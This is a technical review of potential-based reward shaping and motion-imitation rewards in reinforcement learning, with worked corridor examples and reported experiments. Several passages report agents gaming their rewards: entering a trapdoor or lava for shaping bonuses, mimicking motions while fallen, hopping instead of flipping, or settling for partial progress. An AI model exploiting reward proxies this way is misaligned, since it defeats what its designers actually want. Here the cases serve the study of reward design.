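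Assuming that episodes end can also widen the choice of bonuses. Bahrpeyma reviews Generalized Reward Matching, which uses this assumption to let a bonus depend on everything that has happened so far, provided that all of it is subtracted by the end of the episode. Later subtractions have to be larger to make up for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, subtracting 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.111 one step later cancels a bonus of 0.1. Potential-based shaping works on the same principle but is less flexible about when the bonus is subtracted.

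### Terminal states need a potential of zero

When an episode ends in state s_T, the shaping rewards leave a term γ^T Φ(s_T) in the return. If this term differs between terminal states, it can change which policy is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which the agent can move from one state to either of two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Ignoring the −Φ(s) common to both, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the terminal state with zero reward has the higher shaped reward whenever γ is greater than 10/99, or about 0.1.

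The apparent contradiction with the theorem comes from a difference between the mathematics and the usual code. In the mathematics, a terminal state leads back to itself forever. If shaping continued there, each further step would subtract (1 − γ)Φ(s_T) from the agent's reward, and the discounted sum of these subtractions would cancel the γΦ(s_T) term it received for entering. Training code ends the episode on arrival, so the subtractions never happen. Setting Φ to 0 in the terminal state fixes this, because the term for entering is then 0 as well.

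The effect appears in the corridor task if we add a trapdoor beside the last cell of the short corridor. Like the goal, the trapdoor takes 4 moves to reach and ends the episode, but it gives no reward. It is one cell from the goal on the map, so a potential computed from the map is 0.8 there. Suppose the programmer multiplies all the potentials by k and sets the goal's potential to 0, but forgets to set the trapdoor's to 0. Falling in then gives a return of 0.9⁴ × 0.8k − 0.2k, or about 0.325k, while reaching the goal gives 0.729 − 0.2k.

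| k | Short corridor to the goal | Trapdoor, potential kept | Trapdoor, potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.529 | 0.325 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.329 | 0.650 | −0.4 |

Once k exceeds about 1.39, the agent does better by falling into the trapdoor. The error does no harm at k = 1, so a programmer might well discover it only after making the shaping stronger. Setting the trapdoor's potential to 0 makes falling in worth the same as never arriving, whatever the value of k.

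The final move must receive its full shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is why entering the corridor's goal brings a shaping reward of −0.8. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, and here explains why that fails. The agent would then keep the potential of the last state before the end, so two endings could still differ in total shaping reward because of the states that lead to them.

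Adding the same constant c to the reward at every step can cause a related problem in tasks that end. In a task that never ends, the constant is harmless because adding it is potential-based shaping with the potential −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In the corridor task, the agent stops receiving c after it enters the goal. Waiting forever in the last cell is then worth 10c and entering the goal is worth 1 + c, so the agent waits if c is above 0.111.

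In Grześ's analysis, any state in which an episode stops, including at a time limit, is terminal for that episode, even if the agent can pass through the same state on another occasion. If the corridor task stops after 10 moves, an agent standing beside the goal at that moment keeps 0.9¹⁰ × 0.8k = 0.279k, which exceeds the 0.729 for the short route when k is above about 2.61. The potential has to be 0 at the cut-off and can keep its ordinary value elsewhere.

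### The same effect from the starting Q-values

Q-learning usually starts with every Q-value set to zero. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a potential-based shaping reward has the same effect as starting the Q-values at the potential and adding no shaping reward.

The proof compares two agents. One starts with Q-values of 0 and receives F. The other receives only the task reward, but its Q-value for every action in state s starts at Φ(s). Give both the same experiences and the same learning rate. On the first move into the short corridor, the shaped agent's table is off by

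0.16 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0.16

and the other agent's table by

0 + 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16

so both make the same correction. From then on, as long as the two tables have changed by equal amounts, the next corrections are equal too. The terms γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s) enter one calculation through the shaping reward and the other through the starting values. By induction, the second table always equals the first plus Φ(s).

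The two agents also behave identically if their action choices depend only on the differences between Q-values. This is true of greedy choice, ε-greedy choice and the softmax rule, which gives better actions exponentially higher probabilities. The agents could behave differently under a rule that chose actions in proportion to their Q-values. With values of 0.3 and 0.1, that rule would pick the first action three times as often as the second, but with 0.6 added to both, it would pick the first only about 1.3 times as often.

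This explains fairly well why shaping can influence learning without changing the goal. The potential acts as a first guess at the value of each state, which the agent gradually revises with experience. Wiewiora concludes that when there are few enough states to store in a table, a programmer can use the potential to set the table's initial values and leave the reward unchanged. The result extends to related methods such as Sarsa, which updates from the action the agent takes next.

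The equivalence does not carry over directly to large tasks, where a neural network replaces the table. The network has no separate entry to fill in for each state, and a correction for one state shifts the estimates for others. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence in that setting. Wiewiora expected that shaping might still help when states are continuous, as with a robot's joint angles.

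### Potentials that change during training

So far Φ has been fixed. Often the designer would like to improve it as training goes on, for example by learning it from the agent's own experience. Some researchers believed that the potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. They attach a time to each potential:

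F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The sum telescopes as before and leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀), so the best action in each state stays the best. They demonstrated this with potentials that they drew at random and that never settled down.

The times matter because the potential added when the agent enters a state must match the potential subtracted when it leaves. Suppose the agent enters the last cell of the short corridor when the cell's potential is 0.8, and the designer then lowers it to 0.5. When the agent leaves, the shaping term must still subtract 0.8. If the code subtracts 0.5, the agent keeps an extra discounted return of 0.729 × 0.3 = 0.219, which is available only on routes through that cell.

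When the potential changes during training, shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing starting Q-values, since values set before training can't reflect later changes. Devlin and Kudenko show that a shaped agent and one given starting Q-values may then explore differently for a while. A single agent still reaches an optimal policy either way, under the usual conditions for convergence. When several agents learn together, a difference in exploration can lead them to a different outcome. Shaping still preserves the set of Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

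Bahrpeyma (2026) accepts the theorem but takes a stricter view of where it applies. If the potential changes on a preset schedule, adding a clock to the environment still gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. If the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or current policy, the problem has to include the agent's internal state, which keeps changing as it learns. Bahrpeyma argues that a guarantee for this larger problem does not automatically apply to the original environment. The sum telescopes regardless of why the potential changed, so the doubt is mainly about whether standard results on learning still hold when the reward changes along with the learner.

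Many algorithms use replay, storing past transitions with their rewards and training on them repeatedly. If the potential changes during training, the stored shaping rewards may be out of date. Updating only the γΦ(s′) term stops the shaping terms from cancelling across successive steps. If both terms are recomputed with the current potential, the agent always trains on a properly shaped task, but that task changes with each update to the potential, and the theorem does not cover how well an algorithm learns under those changes.

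Müller and Kudenko (2026) take this second route in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They show a vision-language model pairs of images from a simulated robot task and ask which image is closer to a goal described in words. They train a potential on the answers and recompute all the stored shaping rewards after each round of training. The vision-language model is small and often wrong, which would be dangerous if its judgements were used directly as the reward. They argue that its errors in a potential can slow the agent down but can't make a bad policy optimal.

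They set the potential to 0 in terminal states and keep it below 0.9 everywhere else, while the task reward for reaching the goal is 1. The potential subtracted on the last step is therefore always smaller than the task reward, so the agent always receives a positive reward when it succeeds. The theorem does not require the 0.9 bound. In the corridor task, the shaped reward for entering the goal is 1 − 0.8k, which is negative for k above 1.25. The short route is still optimal then, but an agent that has only begun to learn would be punished for its first success.

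## What the guarantee does not promise about learning speed

The theorem establishes which policies are optimal, but not how soon a learner finds one or what it does before then. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) treat these questions separately in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*. For a task with three states, they calculated the return of all four possible policies under several potentials, one of them up to 20 times as large as the task's rewards, and the same policy was best every time. A learner cannot do that calculation. It has to rely on the rewards it has received so far, and a large misleading potential can dominate those for a long time. Even a potential that only slows learning can slow it so much that the training budget runs out before the learner has learned anything.

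### The ideal potential and a bad one

Ng, Harada and Russell singled out one potential as especially good: V*(s), the best return available from state s. With Φ = V*, the expected shaped reward for action a is

E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) ] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is 0 for an optimal action, and for any other action it is minus the return that the action loses. At the start of the corridor task, stepping into the short corridor gives 0, staying gives −0.073 and stepping into the long corridor gives −0.139. The agent no longer has to wait for information about the goal to spread back through the table, because each reward already contains it.

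A bad potential can keep an agent from reaching the goal even though it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose the designer gives the first cell of the long corridor a potential of 1 and every other state 0. The shaping reward is then 0.9 for entering that cell, −0.1 for each step spent waiting there and −1 for leaving it in either direction. Suppose also that a Q-learner starts with a table of zeros, has a learning rate of 1 and always picks the action with the highest Q-value. If it goes on from that cell and comes back before it has ever reached the goal, it will never reach the goal. Its Q-value for going on is −1, while the Q-values for waiting and stepping back fall towards −1 with repetition but always stay above it, so it never goes on again. At the start, the Q-value for re-entering the cell always stays above 0, which is the table's value for the short corridor, so the learner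 never takes that route either.

Occasional random actions would free this agent eventually. Without any shaping, though, it would have stumbled on the goal after about 36 steps.

### When theory predicts faster learning

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a good potential may not save much experience by itself. With Φ = V*, an agent could act well by looking one step ahead, but an ordinary algorithm doesn't know this and keeps trying to work out long-term consequences at the full discount factor. Their remedy is to shorten the problem as well. Given a guess h at V*, the agent trains with

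r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ E[h(s′)]  and  γ̃ = λγ

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the original task. At λ = 0 the agent considers only the next step and relies on h for everything after it. In the corridor task, the distance potential 1 − d/5 is good enough for this: an agent that always takes the step with the largest r + 0.9h(s′) already follows an optimal policy. With the bad potential above, the same agent would walk into the first cell of the long corridor and stay there, because a shortened task no longer has the guarantee. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise λ towards 1 as training goes on.

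They prove that a policy's shortfall from the best return splits exactly into two parts. The regret comes from solving the shortened task imperfectly, and the bias comes from solving the shortened task in place of the original. A smaller λ makes the regret easier to reduce but may increase the bias. For rewards between 0 and 1, if h is within ε of V* in every state, after adding whatever constant fits best, then

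bias ≤ ε (1 − λγ)² / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, that allows a bias of about 35ε. The bound is loose (it still allows ε at λ = 1, where the true bias is 0), and it depends on the worst error anywhere, which is hard to control when there are many states. They get a more useful result for heuristics that satisfy

max over a of { r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] } ≥ h(s)

in every state, so that looking one step ahead never reveals the guess as too high. The bias then depends only on how far h underestimates V* along the optimal policy's own path. The distance potential passes this test. The bad one fails it in the cell with potential 1, where the best next step supports a value of only 0.9.

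Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, locate the saving elsewhere, in the states an agent never has to explore. They consider episodes of H steps in a task with finitely many states, and assume that the designer has an estimate Ṽ such that

V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

for every state and some known β of at least 1. This gives a ceiling on what each state can be worth. If an action's reward plus the ceiling of the state it leads to falls short of what the agent could get anyway, the agent can drop the action, and with it every state it could reach only that way.

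The same reasoning works with discounted values in the corridor task, where the short route is worth 0.729 from the start and the long one 0.590. If the ceilings overstate the true values by less than about 23%, the agent can rule out the long corridor and ignore all five of its cells after a few visits. With looser ceilings, it can't rule out any of those cells.

Gupta and colleagues measure regret as the total return lost over T episodes while learning. Without logarithmic factors, the main term of their bound is

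H · βṼ_max · √( |S_remain| · |A| · T )

where S_remain is the set of states that the ceilings fail to rule out, |A| is the number of actions and Ṽ_max is the largest value of Ṽ. The comparable bound without shaping has H² in front and counts every state. A second term depends on how clearly the bad actions fall short, but grows only with the logarithm of T.

In Gupta and colleagues' simulated mazes, the gain was large when the agent started in the middle with the goal at one end, since half the maze was irrelevant. It was much smaller in a single corridor where all exploration led the same way. The simulations built Ṽ by distorting the true V*, so they started from better information than most designers have. The theorem also covers a different algorithm from ordinary potential-based shaping, one that uses Ṽ to scale exploration bonuses and cap value estimates and never adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)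 to the reward. The result is good evidence that prior knowledge can reduce exploration, but it doesn't establish that potential-based shaping does so.

Cheng and colleagues tested potential-based shaping on simulated robots using soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. Over 30 runs per method, the shaped agents did worse than agents trained on the original reward. On a reaching task with a sparse reward, both struggled, while Cheng and colleagues' own method, which shortens the horizon, reached the best performance much faster. They suggest that shaping did worse because it changed the size of the rewards, and soft actor-critic is very sensitive to reward size. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tuned the basic settings on the unshaped reward and then tuned the schedule for λ separately for each task.

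### Scale and offset

The theorem treats two potentials as equivalent if they differ by the same constant in every non-terminal state. A learner may not. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the first time Q-learning tries an action. If every Q-value starts at Q₀, the first correction raises the action's Q-value only when

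R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

With Q₀ = 0, the shaped reward has to be positive. Ideally, it is positive for every step that makes progress and no others. The two distance potentials from the corridor task differ by 1 in every non-terminal state, and this changes which moves have a positive shaped reward. The last row adds the pit beside the start, which ends the episode with no reward.

| First move from the start | Shaped reward with Φ = 1 − d/5 | Shaped reward with Φ = −d/5 |
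|---|---|---|
| Into the short corridor | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Stay | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Into the long corridor | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Into the pit | −0.20 | 0.80 |

If a greedy agent happens to stay in place on its first move, the negative potential gives it a positive reward, so it keeps staying and never tries another action. With the positive potential, the estimated value of staying falls below that of the untried actions, so the agent tries one of them next.

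Even V* doesn't escape this dependence. On a 25 × 25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used Φ = V* and varied only the starting Q-values. Agents that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. From 1, every action is a disappointment, so the agent has to try them all repeatedly. From −1, even a mildly bad action can look like an improvement, and the agent repeats it. Starting at 0 worked quickly but took longer to settle, because an optimal action earns exactly 0 and ties with untried ones. The best choice was a value just below 0. (The paper prints 0.01, but its argument calls for a negative number.)

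Starting values are awkward to set in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko shift the potential to match them. Adding b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential adds b to the reward of every step that does not end the episode. They choose b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting value and r is the task's usual reward per step. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, only agents with the matching b converged within 250,000 steps for each of three starting values.

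The shift is less reliable when each step gives a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and Q₀ = 0, the matching b of 1 lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Terminal potentials must stay at 0, so ending the episode anywhere, even by running out of time, tends to bring a large positive reward. In some runs, the agent got stuck returning to the spot where an earlier episode had been cut off. The shift did help a neural-network agent on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill and each step also gives a reward of −1. Setting b = 1 gave the best policies on that task over ten runs.

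Scaling the potential cannot replace shifting it. For a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with Q₀ = 0, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require every potential to lie between 0 and 1. If a potential is above 1, the last step into the goal can bring a penalty, as in the corridor task.

Small steps cause trouble inside these limits too. With a positive potential, an improvement of δ earns a negative shaping reward whenever

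δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

If both corridors were ten times as long, the distance potential would be 1 − d/50 and each step forward would raise it by 0.02. With γ = 0.9, that is too little to offset the discounting anywhere on the short route, so every correct step before the last would earn a small penalty. Staying in place would earn a larger one, but an agent whose value estimates start at zero would still lower its estimate for each correct step it tried, and would try the untried actions before repeating that step. An exponential potential, which grows by a fixed factor with each unit of progress, gives a bonus for every step forward if the factor is large enough.

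### Stepping into lava

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents with PPO on a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. Like the pit in the table above, the lava is a hazard, and stepping into it ends the episode with no task reward. Their potentials were negative distances to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Terminal states had a potential of 0, as the theorem requires.

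A negative potential rises towards zero as the agent makes progress, and any terminal state sets it to zero at once. Halfway to the goal by straight-line distance, stepping into lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about +0.12. The discounted shaping rewards still add up to 1 whether the episode ends in lava or at the goal, so lava is never the optimal choice. But an agent that has not yet reached the goal can judge its actions only by their immediate rewards, and stepping into lava gives the largest one.

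The experiment compared a potential based on straight-line distance with one based on the shortest path around walls and lava. The agent saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 square of cells around it and had no memory. The learning score below is the success rate averaged over training, and early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of 3 million steps. Each figure is the mean of ten runs.

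| Potential | Learning score, 7 × 7 view | Early deaths, 7 × 7 view | Learning score, 5 × 5 view | Early deaths, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 22.5% | 0.44 | 18.7% |
| Straight line | 0.45 | 53.3% | 0.45 | 58.2% |
| Shortest path | 0.84 | 28.9% | 0.79 | 43.0% |

The straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths and did not detectably speed up learning. The shortest-path potential also raised deaths, but its agents learned much faster, because the unshaped agent's main difficulty was finding the gap and this potential led straight through it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar preregistered the speed comparisons. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 after correction) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The death-rate comparisons were exploratory, though the differences are large and were expected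 from the mechanism.

Extra deaths only waste time in simulation, but on a physical robot they would matter even if the final policy were perfect. Raising the potential by 1 would remove the immediate gain from lava, as it does for the pit, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried that shift only in a maze with walls and no lava, where they hoped it would fix a different problem. With the 5 × 5 view, all ten unshaped agents had learned, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential had gone round in loops and never learned. After the shift, two of ten still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

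Potential-based shaping was still far safer than the obvious alternative, which rewarded each reduction in straight-line distance without penalizing moves away. None of the 20 agents trained with that alternative learned either task.

### The same terms in both forms on a humanoid

Grid worlds are easy to analyse but very different from robotics problems, where most engineers use direct bonuses. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared direct bonuses with potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid learning to run at commanded speeds. The baseline reward encouraged the robot to track those speeds, move smoothly, and avoid falls and excessive forces. The researchers added three shaping terms, either as direct bonuses or as potentials, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned leg joints. They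 tuned the weights for each form, trained ten agents per condition, and judged the agents on the baseline reward alone.

All conditions reached similar performance. The potential-based agents learned slightly faster and scored slightly higher, a difference that Jeon and colleagues call marginal. The potential-based agents were also more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct bonuses and 2.025 for no shaping.

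The two kinds of agent differed most clearly when the weight of one term at a time was varied from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. When the direct bonuses were large, the agent sacrificed running to collect them. This was especially true of the bonus for staying upright, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The potential-based agents changed much less. Even at the tuned weights, the direct bonus held the body at 0.596 metres, almost exactly the designer's guess, while with the potential it settled at 0.639 metres.

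These agents did not have the full guarantee. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable with the correct γ in the shaping term, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while training with a discount factor of 0.99. This differs from correct shaping by (1 − γ)Φ(s′), which is a direct bonus at 1% of the weight. That is small enough to explain why the weights mattered so little. Even at ten times the tuned weight, the direct bonus has only a tenth of the tuned weight. An engineer who spends weeks adjusting weights may value this tolerance more than a modest gain in speed.

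### When invariance is unwanted

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, give up invariance deliberately. They train language models on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged database, and they know the correct state of the files after each stage. A program uses this to score progress Φ from 0 to 1. An attempt τ that ends in state s_T earns

R(τ) = 1 if it passes, otherwise 0, plus λΦ(s_T)

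with λ = 0.25. Potential-based shaping would set the final potential to 0. Keeping it means that unfinished work earns something.

Their reason is the training method, which compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts fail and only success counts, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. With groups of eight, this happens in 66% of groups for a model that succeeds 5% of the time, and in 92% for one that succeeds 1% of the time. Strict invariance would not help when the method compares whole attempts. Every attempt begins with Φ = 0, so if the final potential is also 0 and there is no discounting, each attempt's shaping rewards would add up to 0 and the failed attempts would still tie.

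Hu and colleagues give up the guarantee that the best policy under the training reward is the one that finishes most often. Any single success still beats any single failure, since a success earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, but a policy that never succeeds can earn more on average than one that sometimes does. Suppose one policy passes 15% of the time and otherwise makes no progress, while another always completes 90% of the work and never passes. The first earns 0.1875 on average and the second 0.225, so training favours the policy that never finishes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the preference can reverse in this way when outcomes are random. A smaller λ makes this less likely. Without the guarantee, the progress measure also has to be right, so they test theirs against deliberate attempts to cheat.

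The experimental support is modest. With a model of 9 billion parameters, the progress reward gave a mean score of 0.29. Rewarding success alone gave 0.25, no better than the untrained model. The model trained with the progress reward solved 11% of tasks at least once in five attempts, against 6% with the success reward. The reported fractions suggest that the test had only 18 tasks, so this would be two tasks against one. Hu and colleagues did not include a version with the final potential set to 0, so it is unclear how much of the gain required changing the objective.

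Hounwanou and colleagues hold that systems using a language model's feedback as reward should either use the potential-based form or justify departing from it. Hu and colleagues' justification is strongest when success is so rare that training on it alone makes no progress. It weakens as the model improves, because the groups then contain successes to learn from, while the model still has an incentive to settle for partial work.

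## Scoring the agent frame by frame against a recording

Bonuses based on distance or progress suit tasks with a clear end point, such as stacking a brick or reaching a cell on a map. They work poorly for a backflip, because the designer cares how the body moves at every moment, and a formula for that is hard to write. The designer can instead use a recording of someone doing a backflip. At each step, the program picks one frame of the recording and gives a larger bonus the closer the agent's state is to that frame.

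The simplest way to pick the frame is by time step, so that the agent's tenth step is compared with the recording's tenth frame. This makes the bonus sensitive to timing. Suppose the agent in the corridor task gets a bonus whenever it is in the same cell as the demonstration at the same time step. Walking straight down the long corridor earns the bonus in all five cells. An agent that waits at the start for one step and then walks the same route is always one cell behind, so it earns nothing. A bonus that fell off gradually with distance would give the late agent partial credit, but the one-step delay would still reduce its bonus on every later step.

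### DeepMimic's reward

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) used a clock of this kind to teach simulated characters to walk, cartwheel, kick and flip. Most of their recordings were motion-capture clips of people, between half a second and 5 seconds long. A clip gives the body's pose in each frame but not the forces that produced it, so the agent has to learn which actions reproduce the motion.

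The clock is a number called the phase. It rises steadily from 0 at the start of the clip to 1 at the end, and returns to 0 if the motion repeats, as walking does. The agent receives the phase along with the state of its body, because otherwise it would not know which frame it was about to be scored against.

Thirty times a second, the agent chooses a target angle for each joint, and the program compares the resulting motion with the current frame in four ways. Each comparison gives a sum of squared errors, E, and a score of exp(−kE), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Here is the calculation for one made-up frame of the humanoid character, which has 12 joints:

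| What the score compares | Weight | k | Made-up error | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rotations | 0.65 | 2 | each joint off by 0.1 radians (about 6°), E = 0.12 | 0.65 × exp(−0.24) = 0.511 |
| Joint velocities | 0.1 | 0.1 | each joint off by 0.5 radians per second, E = 3 | 0.1 × exp(−0.3) = 0.074 |
| Positions of hands and feet | 0.15 | 40 | each of the four off by 5 cm, E = 0.01 | 0.15 × exp(−0.4) = 0.101 |
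| Centre of mass | 0.1 | 10 | off by 10 cm, E = 0.01 | 0.1 × exp(−0.1) = 0.090 |

The frame earns 0.776 out of a possible 1. Doubling every error would cut that to 0.376. When errors are large, reducing them slightly barely changes the score. With every joint off by 0.5 radians, the pose score is 0.002, and reducing each error to 0.4 radians raises it only to 0.021. A character that has lost the motion altogether therefore gets very little guidance back to it.

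When the character also has a task, its reward is 0.7 times the imitation score plus 0.3 times a task reward. For kicking a target, the task reward is 1 once the foot has hit it and exp(−4 × squared distance from foot to target) before that. If the foot in the made-up frame were half a metre from the target, the task reward would be 0.368 and the total reward for the frame would be 0.654.

Peng and colleagues tested what each part of the reward contributed by training characters without it. In one task, a character had to hit randomly placed targets with a spin kick. The recording contains no information about where the targets are, so a character trained only to imitate it hit 19% of them. With the task reward alone it hit 55%, and with both rewards it hit 99%. When the task was to throw a ball at a target, characters succeeded 5% of the time with the imitation reward alone, 75% with both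 rewards and 93% with the task reward alone. However, the character trained with the task reward alone ran towards the target with the ball in its hand instead of learning to throw.

So the imitation score sometimes helps with the task and sometimes makes the agent succeed less often in exchange for a motion that looks right. An animator would gladly accept that trade, because the look of the motion is part of the product. For someone who only wants the agent to hit the target, the imitation score in the second case is a shaping reward that has made the final behaviour worse.

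### Starting in mid-air and stopping at a fall

The reward alone was not enough to teach the acrobatic skills. An agent that always starts a backflip from the ground has to jump almost perfectly before it reaches any of the high-scoring frames in the air. Early on it also can't land, so jumping scores worse than staying put. Peng and colleagues therefore started each episode from a random frame of the clip, with the character in that frame's pose and moving at its speed. Some episodes begin upside down in mid-air, so the agent can learn to land before it learns to jump. Like Salimans and Chen's method for Montezuma's Revenge, this needs a simulator that can place the agent in any state.

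The second change was to end the episode when the torso or head touched the ground, leaving the character with no reward for the remaining time. This punishes falling only because the scores are never negative. If the reward were a penalty for the gap from the recording, the agent could gain by falling, as it could by jumping into the pit beside the corridor.

The table gives the average return as a share of the maximum possible. Each test episode starts from a fixed state and continues after a fall.

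| Skill | Random starts and early ending | Early ending only | Random starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

Ending episodes early made a large difference for every skill except walking. Without it, some characters fell and copied the recorded movements while lying on the ground, which still earned part of the score. Most of these figures come from a single training run, although Peng and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across repeated runs.

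The scores make random starts look less important than they are. The backflip agent trained without them scored 0.730, only 0.06 below the one trained with them, but it never did a backflip. The researchers looked at the motion and found that it made a small backward hop and stayed upright. Presumably a hop resembles a flip closely enough during the crouch, take-off and landing to collect most of the reward. I would take this as a warning that average similarity scores in general can differ little between an agent that performs a move and one that doesn't.

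### From animated characters to humanoid robots

Recent humanoid robots learn from much the same reward. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, kept the exponential scores but changed most of the setup around them.

Their main change is in how they handle drift. After a push or a slip, a robot ends up slightly to one side of its position in the recording. DeepMimic scores hands, feet and centre of mass by their absolute position, so a character that has drifted 30 cm loses about 0.21 of its reward in every frame, even if its form is perfect. Before each comparison, BeyondMimic shifts the reference body horizontally to where the robot is standing and turns it to face the same way, but leaves its height unchanged. The robot can then carry on from its new position without trying to jump back. A designer who cares about the path can add a separate score for it. In the version that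 *PHUMA* (2025) lists, the same 30 cm drift would lose the robot 0.32 points out of a maximum of 5.

BeyondMimic has simpler and more forgiving scores than DeepMimic. It uses four equally weighted scores, for the position, rotation, linear velocity and angular velocity of selected body parts. DeepMimic's score for hands and feet drops to 37% when each is about 8 cm out of place, while BeyondMimic's position score, according to figures in *PHUMA*, drops that far only at a typical error of 30 cm. Three penalties protect the hardware by discouraging joints near their limits, sudden changes of command and collisions between the robot's own parts.

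Liao and colleagues also end the episode when the robot departs too far from the recording, for instance in the height of a hand or foot, even if it hasn't fallen. They divide the recording into one-second pieces and start more episodes in the pieces that lead to failures, rather than choosing starting frames evenly. On three recordings, each several minutes long, training with even sampling stalled at a cartwheel, a spinning jump or a balance and had not recovered after 30,000 iterations. With the weighted sampling, the robot completed all three in simulation after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations.

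They trained the policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. The robot did two cartwheels in a row, sprinted out and back, and jumped with a full turn in the air. It failed occasionally, mostly when its estimate of its own position drifted, which could happen while it was getting up from the floor.

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adapted BeyondMimic's training settings to train a single policy on more than 100 million frames of human motion. On a real G1, the policy completed 123 of 124 motions, attempting each once. Measured relative to the pelvis, body parts were on average 25.7 mm from their correct positions, compared with 22.3 mm in simulation. The average error was larger for the feet, at 53.7 mm on the robot and 29.0 mm in simulation. These figures exclude drift across the floor. An attempt counted as a failure only if the height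 of the pelvis, a hand or a foot was off by more than 25 cm.

The recordings no longer have to come from a motion-capture studio. In *ZEST*, Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robots on motion capture, ordinary video and hand-made animation, some of it physically impossible to copy exactly. Boston Dynamics' Atlas (about 1.8 m tall and 100 kg) learned an army crawl and a short breakdance, and the four-legged Spot learned a continuous backflip. For the hardest motions, the simulator at first supports the robot's body with an artificial force, which fades to zero as tracking improves. Each skill on hardware has its own policy, which takes about 10 hours to train on one graphics processor, whereas Peng and colleagues often needed several days for one skill.

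### Following a video at the agent's own pace

All these systems are given the joint angles in the recording. A video has only pixels, which may look different from what the agent sees, and events in it may happen at a different speed. Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018), in *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, dealt with both problems in three Atari games with very sparse rewards. Their videos differed from the agent's screen in colour, resolution and cropping, and some had text or a picture of the player on top. The videos also didn't record which buttons the player had pressed.

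The solution was an embedding, a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers so that images with the same meaning get similar lists. Nobody had labelled which frames of different videos matched, so the network learned from two substitute tasks. The first was to classify how far apart in time two frames of the same video were, from no gap up to 200 frames. The second was to do the same for a frame and a snippet of sound. To do either task well across several videos, the network has to learn how the game changes over time, and the colours of a particular video help little with that.

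Aytar and colleagues tested their embedding by taking a frame of one video, finding the closest frame in a second video, and then finding the frame of the first video closest to that one. With a good embedding, the final frame should be within one frame of the starting frame. This happened for 44.2% of frames with their embedding and for 30.5% when they compared raw pixels. When they matched frames through three videos instead of two, the figures were 27.5% and 8.4%.

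The reward uses one further video, with a checkpoint every 16 frames, or about once a second. The agent earned 0.5 when its own screen was similar enough to the next checkpoint or the one after. Once it had reached a checkpoint, only later ones counted. The reward therefore depended on the order of the checkpoints, not on when the agent reached them. In the corridor task, with a checkpoint in each cell of the long corridor, the agent that waited one step at the start would collect all five bonuses, each one step later. An agent could not earn more by standing still, because each checkpoint gave its reward only once.

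| Average score | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human player | 4,743 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| Best earlier agent using demonstrations | 4,660 | 57 | 42,457 |
| Checkpoint reward only | 37,233 | 54,912 | 98,213 |
| Checkpoint reward and game score | 58,175 | 76,813 | 98,763 |

In 2018 these were the first agents to convincingly beat the average human on all three games. The third row is surprising because that agent never received the game's own reward. The scores come from the best policy for each game. Salimans and Chen's agent scored higher on Montezuma's Revenge in the same year, but it needed a recording made in its own copy of the game.

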